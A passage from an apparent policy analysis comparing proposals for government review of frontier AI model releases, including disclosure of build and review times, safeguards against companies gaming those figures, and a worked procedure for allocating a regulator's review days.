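The two leading American developers differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to launch, but would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan describes this as a well-funded government testing team attached to a disclosure rule. The proposal avoids giving one official control over what a company may release, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim, but it relies on reputation and later lawsuits to deter a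 catastrophe.

Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models and offers lawmakers a set of options. In one of them, an agency could act when:

- a developer hasn't published a required report or completed a required evaluation;
- the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator didn't have enough time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

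The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

The condition about time and access is the most relevant to release intervals. It would make a rushed review a violation without setting a number of days, so reviewers could spend a week on a minor model and two months on an unusual one. But the meaning of "sufficient" would be open to dispute in every case until the agency or a court had settled a few. Adding the EU code's 20 business days as a minimum would remove much of the doubt.

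### Publishing build time and review time

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers start, without waiting for a law, by publishing how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The team would write down beforehand what the review must cover, including what the model can now do, what users can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

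The numbers alone don't require anyone to wait. Each laboratory would therefore also publish, in advance, a rule for what it must finish before the next major step, such as training or releasing the following model. The rule might require the company to:

- complete certain evaluations;
- resolve each listed uncertainty or accept it in writing;
- finish reviewing any serious incident.

If a developer releases a model on March 1 and its outside team needs 60 days to review it, the review ends on April 30. If the developer's own rule requires the review to be complete before the next release, and another model is ready to launch on March 23, the developer has to wait 38 days or break the rule in public and explain why.

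At first, breaking a rule would carry no other penalty. The paper proposes adding a mandatory pause later, through a contract that would take effect once enough laboratories had signed, to avoid binding one company while its rivals carry on. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. That gives them an interest in the idea, though a developer could publish the numbers without buying anything.

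Both numbers are easy to manipulate:

| Number | How a developer could change it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | Start the clock late or stop it early | Log each stage from the first training run to release |
| Time to check | Define the review narrowly, or declare it complete while questions remain open | An outside body defines completion before the review starts |
| Time to check | Start the clock only when the last piece of access arrives | Log the date of each request for access and each reply |
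| Either | Change the counting rules between models | Publish every change beside the new figure |

The paper warns particularly about starting the build clock late, but a late start shortens the measured build time and makes checking look slower by comparison. A developer that wanted to seem well supervised would be more likely to start the clock early, for example by counting small experiments before the main training run. Logging every stage would expose either distortion.

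Accurate figures can also mislead, because a developer that builds several models at once may release the next one before a review ends, even if the review is much shorter than the build time. The review time should therefore be compared with both the release interval and the build time. The rule about what must come first is more useful than either comparison, because it identifies the work that is unfinished.

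### A procedure for choosing

No single design covers every kind of release, so a regulator would have to combine them. It could work through these steps:

1. **Count the releases.** List each developer's launches, updates and new tools for the past six months, under a written rule, and keep the three counts separate.
2. **Set aside what nobody can undo.** A model that anyone can download, or one that may cross a threshold for dangerous capability, needs a review before release by someone who can hold it back. This applies however short the interval is.
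3. **Work out the days available.** Multiply the number of teams by 365, take off a quarter for other work, and divide by the number of reviews. If the answer is below 28 days, cut the number of reviews before cutting their length, since reviewers with one to three weeks mostly find obvious problems.
4. **Sort the remaining changes.** Approve a range in advance where tests can measure the behavior that matters and the developer can restore the old version. Take notices for the others and examine some at random.
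5. **Add standing access** for any developer that uses its most capable models internally before release, or whose agents can reach outside systems.
6. **Write down the defaults.** Decide who may extend a late review and for how long, and what evidence justifies withdrawing a model.

Suppose a regulator has three teams and about 820 review days a year, and the three developers it oversees together launch 49 models in that time, 18 of them new top models. Reviewing every launch would allow about 17 days each, too short for most of the useful work. Reviewing only the new top models would allow about 46 days each.

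The regulator could instead spend 28 days on each top model, or 504 days in total. Agreeing with each developer on one range of everyday updates would take 45 days per developer, or another 135 days. The remaining 180 days or so would cover six full reviews, chosen at random from the 31 launches that went ahead on a notice. If developers had seriously misdescribed four of those 31 launches, the regulator would have a 60 percent chance of picking at least one of the four.

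The plan would not work if release intervals halved. Reviews of the 36 top models would then take 1,008 days a year, and the regulator would need a fourth team even without examining any notices.
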